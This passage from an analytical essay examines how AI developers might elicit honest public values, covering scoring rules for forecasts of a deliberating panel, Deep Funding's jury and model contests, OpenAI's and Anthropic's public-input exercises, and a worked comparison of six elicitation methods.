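Cowen's objection seems right for the company's problem, because the company's users disagree about what they want. It seems less damaging elsewhere. One of Hanson's examples is monetary policy, where he says specialists largely agree on what they want (growth, low inflation, low unemployment) and mostly disagree about how to get it.

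Hanson's detailed design includes one bet on values. A second market can veto a policy if traders clearly expect it to lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later. Someone who notices that the current measure leaves out something important can bet that the representatives will come to agree.

### Forecasting a verdict

The company could take that idea further and settle every bet by a later value judgement. Econlib's *individual truths democratic truths expert truths and market truths* suggests judging whether eating meat is immoral by a market on whether the United States will ban meat from live animals by 2100. This seems a poor test. Congress might ban meat because a cheap substitute had ruined the farmers, and the traders would die before the bets paid out. The company can get a better verdict sooner by asking a random panel of users to hear the arguments and then vote.

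Suppose a company has 1,000 questions on which its assistant could give either a balanced summary (B) or its own view (V). Forecasters, who may be people or AI models, state the probability that most of a panel would choose B for each question. The company then draws 50 questions at random for the panel to decide. For each one, it pays every forecaster 100 × (1 − (q − x)²) dollars, where q is the forecaster's stated probability and x is 1 if the panel chooses B and 0 if it chooses V.

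Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of B at 0.8 on the minimum wage question. If the company draws that question, her honest forecast earns $96 when the panel chooses B and $36 when it chooses V, for an average of $84. Claiming certainty would earn her $80 on average, and saying 0.5 would earn $75. Because the question has only a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn, these averages fall to $4.20, $4.00 and $3.75, but the honest forecast still earns the most. Over 1,000 questions like this one, she expects to earn $200 more by being honest than by claiming certainty.

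The draw has to be random. Suppose the company instead sent the panel the questions users complained about, and users complained four times as often about questions on which the panel would choose V. Among the questions that reached the panel, the forecaster's 0.8 would become 0.5 (0.8 × 1 against 0.2 × 4). She is paid only for those questions, so she would do best to say 0.5, even though the company needs her 0.8. The forecasters also must not know the draw in advance, or they would have no reason to think about the other 950 questions.

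### Models against a jury

Deep Funding has tried something close to this. It divides money among the free software projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain network. Jurors compare two projects at a time, saying which has been more valuable to Ethereum and by what factor. Competing AI models assign a weight to every project, and the organizers score the models by how well their weights match the jurors' comparisons.

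Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, explain that the contest for models measures squared error on the logarithms of these factors. If one juror says that a project is worth twice as much as another and a second juror says eight times, the best forecast is four times, which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. A modeller therefore does best to aim for the jury's average opinion, at least if her reward rises steadily with accuracy. (A few large prizes for the top entries would again encourage gambling. Yeung and colleagues mention modellers who submit several entries in the hope that one wins.)

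In a trial in late 2025, jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 software projects. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a progress report from the organizers, reports that 30 models competed and that the winner's weights determined how the funds were divided. Traders also bet more than 10,000 dollars on the same judgements. Of ten modellers subsidized to trade, five made a profit and three a small loss. These results don't show how well the models would have predicted comparisons that no juror made, which is what matters for the company's other 950 questions. For the next round, the organizers planned to use market prices to divide 350,000 dollars among 98 projects and the software they rely on.

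Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for such software, ran a related test earlier in 2025. Eleven models predicted how one of its rounds would distribute 1.5 million dollars. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guesswork. But the public contributed to that round, so the models were predicting a crowd's choices rather than a considered judgment. The winning models relied on signs of popularity, such as how many people had given to a project before.

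The need for a secret draw showed up in practice too. One entrant quoted in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* almost perfectly matched the jury weights that the organizers had already published, and found that changing the weights of other projects did not change the current score.

### Reward models are label forecasters

AI developers already run a scheme of this kind on a huge scale, since they train reward models by scoring forecasts of labellers' clicks. If a share p of labellers pick B and the model gives B a probability of q, its average penalty is

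−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals p.

Suppose 55 percent of labellers prefer B to V, and all of them click honestly. The best forecast is 0.55, with an average penalty of 0.69. Now suppose some of V's supporters guess that the company wants B and click on that instead, so that B gets 70 percent. Forecasting 0.70 now gives an average penalty of 0.61, while forecasting 0.55 gives 0.66, so training would push a model that knew the labellers' real preferences away from them. The dishonest clicks also lower the best possible penalty from 0.69 to 0.61, because a 70–30 split is easier to forecast than a 55–45 one. A developer therefore can't conclude from a falling penalty that people are being more honest.

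The panel scheme differs from this mainly in the quality and timing of the labels. A panel can deliberate, whereas labellers click quickly. Developers also usually collect the clicks before they train the assistant, so some of its answers will score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Hanson raises the same problem for futarchy, where policies chosen to raise measured welfare will also raise the errors in the measurement. The company could catch some of the reward model's errors by drawing its 50 questions for the panel from the finished assistant's answers.

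### Nobody scores the panel

If Ana sits on the panel, paying forecasters for accuracy gives her no reason to be honest. A majority vote between two answers would give her no reason to lie, as long as the questions are separate. But if the panel is asked how much better one answer is, she can gain by exaggerating. In Deep Funding's first round, one juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that this comparison, combined with the rest, gave the favoured project about a quarter of all the funding. Nobody knows whether the juror intended that. Exaggeration was common in any case. The median juror's answer was a factor of 5, while the factors that best reconciled all the answers had a median of 1.8.

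Jurors also often disagreed. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) looked at pairs of projects that exactly two jurors had compared. Among Ethereum's most direct dependencies, the two jurors agreed on the winner in 63 percent of 60 pairs, against 50 percent expected by chance. Among a more varied set of software, they agreed in 89 percent of 28 pairs. Jurors who took longer didn't seem to judge better, though the only measure of their thinking time was the gap between votes. If close value questions behave like the first group, a verdict from one or two people is mostly noise, and the company needs a panel large enough to average it out.

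A shared bias is worse than noise because adding jurors doesn't average it out. Yeung and colleagues show that a well-informed trader will push the price to a project's true value plus the bias she expects from the jury. They suggest hiding the jurors' identities so that traders can't predict the bias. This would conceal one juror's known favourites, but traders could still predict a bias that most jurors share. If panels tend to give the answer that sounds respectable, forecasters will learn to predict that answer even when they think it is wrong, because doing so earns them the most.

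Finding jurors is also hard. Niemerg's jury website had a public launch and a boost from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, but only about 20 people, all unpaid, completed the task. Niemerg recommends that every project seeking money supply at least one juror. That would bring in people who know the software, but also people with a stake in the result.

### Forecasters who influence the verdict

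A forecaster can earn more by making the panel predictable. If she thinks both verdicts are equally likely, she expects 75 dollars from an honest forecast of 0.5. If she could fix the verdict, she would forecast it with certainty and collect 100. She would gain the same 25 dollars from fixing either verdict, so she would choose whichever was easier to bring about. Hanson thinks very few people could harm a country enough to profit from a bet on it, but a panel of twenty is much easier to influence than a national economy.

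The company should therefore keep the panel's names and the drawn questions secret, and keep the forecasts away from the panel. Deep Funding didn't keep forecasts from its jurors. Niemerg's website showed them an AI model's suggested answer next to each comparison, to give them a sense of scale. The suggestions were based on weights by David Gasquez, who won Gitcoin's forecasting contest. Jurors liked the help, but their agreement with a forecast they have just read is weak evidence that the forecast was right.

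### When the forecast guides the decision

If the panel judges a default after living with it, the company can observe a verdict only on the default it installs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that an ordinary scoring rule can reward terrible advice in this situation.

Suppose an expert recommends a default and forecasts whether a panel will approve of it after a month. He thinks B has a 60 percent chance of approval and is certain that the panel would reject refusal (R). Under the quadratic score, he expects 0.76 if he recommends B and forecasts honestly, but 1 if he recommends R and forecasts certain rejection. His forecast for R is also honest, but the score gives him a reason to recommend R because the panel's verdict on it is easier to predict.

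The company can fix this by giving the expert a stake in the result. Let y be 1 if the panel approves and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the chance of approval he reports. The company pays him 100 × (m × y − m²/2) dollars. This is like buying m shares that each pay 100 dollars on approval, with each further fraction of a share costing more than the last. If he recommends B and reports his true estimate of 0.6, he expects 18 dollars. Reporting 0.9 would cut that to 13.50 dollars, and recommending R would earn him at most zero on average. The same formula was used earlier to sell Ana a month with an opinionated assistant, and it works here because the expert now wants the same result as the company.

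Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from any private evidence the payer holds, a payer who wants good recommendations can strictly reward an expert only for revealing his recommendation and the expected value of the recommended option. Suppose a panel rates defaults from 0 to 10 and the company wants the highest average. It can pay the expert to reveal that he expects an average of 6. It can't also pay him to reveal whether he expects everyone to say 6 or half to say 2 and half to say 10, which a company worried about dividing its users would want to know. The method also doesn't help the company choose what counts as value, because it must make that choice before it can sell shares in it. With several experts, the company must stop them from betting against the project, since they could then profit from its failure.

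Hanson's markets face a related problem. Suppose traders expect W to be 0.6 under B. Under V, they expect 0.8 if the company's private tests go well, which has a 30 percent chance, and 0.3 if they don't, for an average of 0.45. But if traders think the company will adopt V only after good tests, the V contract will trade at 0.8, and V will look better than B to anyone who hasn't seen the results. Hanson's answer is to let the people who know the results trade, or to choose the policy directly from the prices at a fixed time. The essay *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that no payment rule can both reward traders for knowing what a policy causes and let the decision-maker act on that knowledge. The company could choose a default at random and settle the bets on that, but it would sometimes have to install the worse default.

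A panel that compares two answers before the company acts avoids most of this. It gives a verdict on the drawn question whatever the forecasts were, and nobody has to observe what would have happened under the option the company didn't choose. However, its members judge V without having lived under it. The protection also doesn't last forever, because if the company installs B because of the forecasts, next year's panel will consist of people used to B.

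### Fifty verdicts for a thousand questions

The reason to accept these difficulties is that careful judgement is scarce. A panel that spends half an hour on each question would need 500 hours to judge all 1,000, but only 25 to judge the 50 in the draw. Deep Funding's 98 projects form 4,753 possible pairs, but its organizers had collected about 200 comparisons when they wrote their progress report.

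The company can also use the draw to estimate how far to trust the forecasts it can't check. If the forecasts match the panel's choice on 45 of the 50 questions, they would probably match it on about 90 percent of the rest, give or take 8 points. This holds whatever the forecasters' motives were, provided they didn't know which questions would count. The company can hire forecasters who have no stake in the default, so its payments don't have to outweigh anything like the 10,000 dollars the default might be worth to Ana.

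Hanson mentions a version of this for the welfare measure itself, which he credits to Peter McCluskey. Representatives would select a large set of hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and juries would later decide a random few of them. Private groups would propose welfare measures, and speculators would bet on which one would match the juries' decisions most often. The company could do the same with written rules for its assistant. Users could then read and dispute the winning rule, which they can't easily do with a thousand separate probabilities.

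## What do current efforts to gather values for AI ask, and how would the alternatives do?

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a set of written rules for its models. In 2025 it asked members of the public how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules afterwards. Anthropic, universities and civil groups have also asked the public about AI. These efforts mostly use ratings, rankings and votes, and rely on people to answer honestly without rewarding them for it.

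### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and rated criteria that a good answer might meet.

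OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent may overstate how well the rules match people's views, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, and the model could have been predicting what people like where the rules were vague.

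OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a reasoning model drafted others, keeping those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. Staff then reviewed the proposals. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post, one change made clear that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics. Many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. It postponed another popular proposal, allowing erotica for adults, until it had worked out safeguards.

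OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the September 2025 version of the Model Spec included improvements from this process. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, including in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, so the current wording may differ.

Suppose Cara, who unlike Ana wants AI models to state their own views, had taken part. About 17 people judged each prompt, so her ranking would have carried some weight on the prompts she saw. But she couldn't easily have told which rule a prompt would affect, and OpenAI changed a rule only if its staff agreed, so she would have gained very little by lying. A company that promised to follow the results would remove much of this protection against lying.

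OpenAI made no such promise. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone on the staff can propose changes and that a broad group of staff approves the final text. The public provided evidence, while OpenAI kept the authority to decide. Coyne warns that a developer that blurs this distinction can seem to pass responsibility for a model's harms to people who never controlled the model. OpenAI was fairly open about which popular proposals it had declined, but it didn't check with participants that its new wording matched what they meant.

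### Why good predictions don't prove honesty

The same survey produced a public dataset of what people want from AI answers, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, participants rated six supplied criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. When a prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average wanted arguments on both sides and opposed a clear one-sided stance, which is close to preferring the balanced summary (B) to the stated view (V).

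Participants had no budget to divide among their ratings, and the method of combining ratings gave surprising weight to criteria that only one person rated. For each criterion an answer meets, it earns the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rate "present both sides" at 5 on average, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. If Cara writes "state the model's own view" and rates it 10, it is also worth 10 × 1 = 10 points, because nobody else sees or rates it. She could outweigh the 16 people by writing the same criterion twice in different words.

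Participants probably didn't know the formula, so few would have tried this. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset, which merges similar criteria and keeps at most four compatible, highly rated ones for each prompt. Merging removes the advantage of repetition, but they acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

To test the criteria, they asked 982 people, some of whom had taken part in the original survey, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75 percent of pairs. The two figures differ partly because people disagree. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer to another, even a perfect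 prediction of the majority's choice will match only 60 percent of individuals.

These results suggest that the criteria capture something about what people choose, but they can't show that anyone was honest. If Cara rates balance at −10 and then ranks the balanced answer last, her rating predicts her ranking perfectly, even if she quite likes balanced answers. The crowd ranking isn't an independent check either, because it is a Borda count, which averages the positions people give each answer. Cara can therefore lower a rival answer's position by ranking it last.

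Exaggeration can even make the predictions better. Suppose 60 people mildly favour a balanced answer and 40 strongly oppose it. If they rate balance honestly, at 2 and −6 respectively, the average is −1.2, so the score favours the unbalanced answer, which only 40 percent of people prefer. If everyone exaggerates to 10 or −10, the average becomes 2, the score favours the balanced answer, and the prediction is right for 60 percent of people. The rankings show only which answer each person prefers, so we can't use them to detect a lie about how strongly someone prefers it.

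Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare five versions of GPT-5. They recommend the criteria mainly for research and diagnosis, and warn that training a model to maximize the score might produce long answers that meet each criterion only superficially.

### Public input at Anthropic

An earlier exercise came closer to letting the public write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The voting platform, Polis, identified two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions, and Anthropic kept the statements with enough support in both.

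Anthropic trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

Requiring support from both groups stops the larger group from imposing its views on the smaller one, but it gives each group a veto. Participants failed to agree on a rule that put the common good before individual rights, or on one that put individual liberty before collective welfare. The veto could tempt people to vote strategically, because Polis forms the groups from their votes. A faction that voted alike on everything might become a group of its own and gain a veto.

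The organizers also made many decisions that could affect the result. Moderation reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. Anthropic then merged similar statements and reworded them for training, though it wasn't sure it should have removed duplicates, since repetition can show that an idea is popular. The public's choices seem to have had little effect on later models. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles. Claude's current constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out the values the company itself wants Claude to follow (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

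Anthropic has since run a much larger survey about AI in general, which polled 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and plans to repeat it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48 percent included curing diseases. They also rated how much they worried about 20 possible harms, and 64 percent worried about job losses. The hopes question works like a crude budget, because choosing one item leaves less room for the others. On the harms question, someone who wanted stricter laws could claim to be very worried about all 20.

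But she might doubt that it would make a difference, since only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Anthropic presented the results alongside policy proposals it had recently announced, and reported no change to Claude's rules.

### Surveys and panels outside the companies

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to the question about Ana's assistant. Participants state their own positions on topics such as abortion and immigration and evaluate AI answers on those topics, which lets the researchers estimate each side's approval separately. Participants gain little by lying in a research study. But if a developer adopted only answers that both sides approved of, someone could block an answer by claiming to be on the other side and disapproving of it. The developer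 could not check which side that person was really on.

Other groups have given people more to consider before they answer. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a national survey that presented arguments for and against 79 ways of handling AI's economic effects. CSAIP combines polling with policy design and doesn't simply endorse the most popular options.

At a forum run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, people discussed AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Stanford FSI reports that participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as the agent asking for approval before completing an action. Conditional answers like these are more useful to a designer than an average rating for "medical agents", though the forum could not verify that people were sincere.

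Google DeepMind has worked on making such discussions easier to run. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)*, participants preferred an AI mediator's summaries of their discussions to those written by people. The AI's final versions included minority views, but the participants' preference doesn't prove that the summaries were faithful.

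Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI to let tens of thousands of people deliberate together, but argues that democratic institutions can't yet govern such a process. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. If an assembly could slow down AI development, companies and campaigners would have much more reason to influence its members than to influence a survey.

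Dai (2026) observes in *Who is the public?* that decision makers don't usually listen to the public's experiences with AI. If they begin to, people will have more reason to answer strategically, and the method of combining their answers will matter more.

### One thousand users, six methods

Suppose Ana's company asks 1,000 users to help choose a common default from the balanced summary (B), the stated view (V) and refusal (R). Of these, 480 have Ana's utilities of 1 for B, 0.6 for V and 0 for R. Another 420 have Cara's utilities of 0.7 for B, 1 for V and 0 for R. The other 100 have utilities of 0.5 for B, 0 for V and 1 for R. A short survey costs the company 2 dollars per person, or 2,000 dollars in total.

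**Plain ratings.** If everyone honestly rates the defaults out of 10, B averages 8.24, V 7.08 and R 1.00. Cara can help V by rating B at 0 instead of 7. If 166 of the 420 people who want V do this, V wins. If all of B's and V's supporters rate each other's favourite at 0, B wins again by 5.30 to 4.20, but the company can no longer see that most people on each side find the other side's favourite fairly acceptable. Ratings are the easiest way to ask how strongly people feel, but they are unreliable once people know that the averages will decide the default.

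**Majority vote on pairs.** In a single vote between B and V, Cara does best by voting for V. B wins 580 to 420, and the company learns how many people prefer each option but not how much they care. Collecting votes costs no more than collecting ratings.

Cara can gain by lying if the company also asks about the other two pairs. If all 420 of V's supporters claim to prefer R to B, R beats B by 520 to 480. B still beats V, and V still beats R, so the votes form a cycle. If the company breaks the cycle by adding up each default's votes across all three pairs, V wins with 1,320 votes to B's 1,060. The company can remove this incentive to lie by asking only about B and V, but then it needs some other reason to exclude R.

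**Random ballot.** Cara names V because she would want it to win if the company drew her ballot. The company gets an honest count of first choices and pays little for the survey. However, it has a 10 percent chance of installing R, which 900 of the 1,000 users like least. If the company treats users' utilities as comparable, the average user's expected utility is 0.70 under the draw, compared with 0.82 if the company installed B. Drawing a new ballot for each conversation would spread the risk, but the assistant would refuse one political question in ten.

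**Quadratic credits.** Each person uses 100 credits to cast votes for or against each default, and the default with the highest net total wins. If Cara made her votes proportional to how far each default is above or below her average utility, she would cast about 6.0 votes for V, 1.8 for B and 7.8 against R, giving V a lead of about 4 over B. But if she expects R to lose anyway, she does better to cast 7.1 votes for V and 7.1 against B, which raises that lead to about 14.

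If everyone else votes in proportion to their utilities, it takes 167 people using Cara's tactic to make V win, one more than under plain ratings. So the budget offers almost no protection against the tactic here. It works better when the ballot combines the question of B or V with separate ones, such as whether the assistant should remember past conversations. Cara then has no reason to pretend to dislike B strongly enough to spend credits on blocking it separately.

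Quadratic voting also takes more effort. If people drop out at the same rate as in Cavaillé and colleagues' study, the company will lose about 60 of its 1,000 respondents.

**Truth-serum payments.** The company asks each user whether they would accept B as the common default and how many others they think would. Cara would accept it, but she can help V by saying she wouldn't. With the numbers from the earlier truth-serum example and a payment of 10 dollars a point, this lie costs her 3.80 dollars on average.

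If Cara has a 1 in 500 chance of deciding the result, that payment is enough to keep her honest unless getting V instead of B is worth more than 1,900 dollars to her. If it is worth 10,000 dollars, the company would have to pay about 53 dollars a point. With the fee that keeps anyone from losing money, the total would be about 10,000 dollars at the lower rate and 50,000 at the higher one. If most respondents are honest and haven't organized a campaign, the company would learn how many people find B acceptable, but not how much more Cara likes V.

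**Forecasts of a deliberating panel.** The company picks 51 users at random to hear arguments and vote on B or V, and asks the others to forecast the result. If the company follows the panel's vote, Cara's forecast can't affect the default, so she may as well forecast honestly. But then the company doesn't need the forecasts. In the earlier scheme with 1,000 questions, however, the forecasts determine the 950 answers the panel never considers.

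Suppose everyone thinks B has a 60 percent chance of winning the panel's vote, and the company pays up to 10 dollars for accuracy on each question that the panel decides. If Cara forecasts zero for B to help V, she loses only 18 cents on average, because the panel has a 1 in 20 chance of deciding that question. If all of V's supporters do the same, the average forecast for B falls from 60 to about 35 percent, and the company would wrongly expect the panel to choose V. The company should therefore use forecasters with no stake in the result instead of its users.

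The company would learn what a panel is likely to decide after careful thought, but not what Cara wants. Paying 51 people 20 dollars an hour to spend half an hour on each of 50 questions would cost about 25,000 dollars. If users were split 580 to 420 in favour of B, a panel of 51 would still choose V about one time in eight by chance, even if nobody changed their mind.

The table compares the six methods, including for personal tastes, where the company can give each person her own setting.

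| Method | Kind of value suited | Is honesty a best response? | Does it measure intensity? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratings | Personal tastes, when each person gets her own favourite | Yes for her own setting; no if averages decide a common rule | Yes, but only if people don't exaggerate | A minority can win by exaggerating |
| Majority vote on pairs | Common rules and moral judgements with two clear options | Yes for a single vote; not always when votes are combined | No | A slight majority can defeat a minority that cares much more |
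| Random ballot | Common rules, when people can tolerate an unpopular result | Yes | No | It can enact something that almost everyone dislikes |
| Quadratic credits | Priorities among several separate common rules | No, because the best votes depend on what others do | Only relative to the other questions | Voters can trade votes or target a rival |
| Truth-serum payments | Moral judgements and views on common rules that polls haven't already covered | Only if others are honest and the payments outweigh the stakes | Not in practice | A campaign can profit from lying |
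| Forecasts of a deliberating panel | Moral judgements and common rules, when there are many questions | Yes for forecasters with no stake; for the panel, it depends on how it votes | Only if the panel reports it honestly | The forecasts are no better than the panel's judgement |
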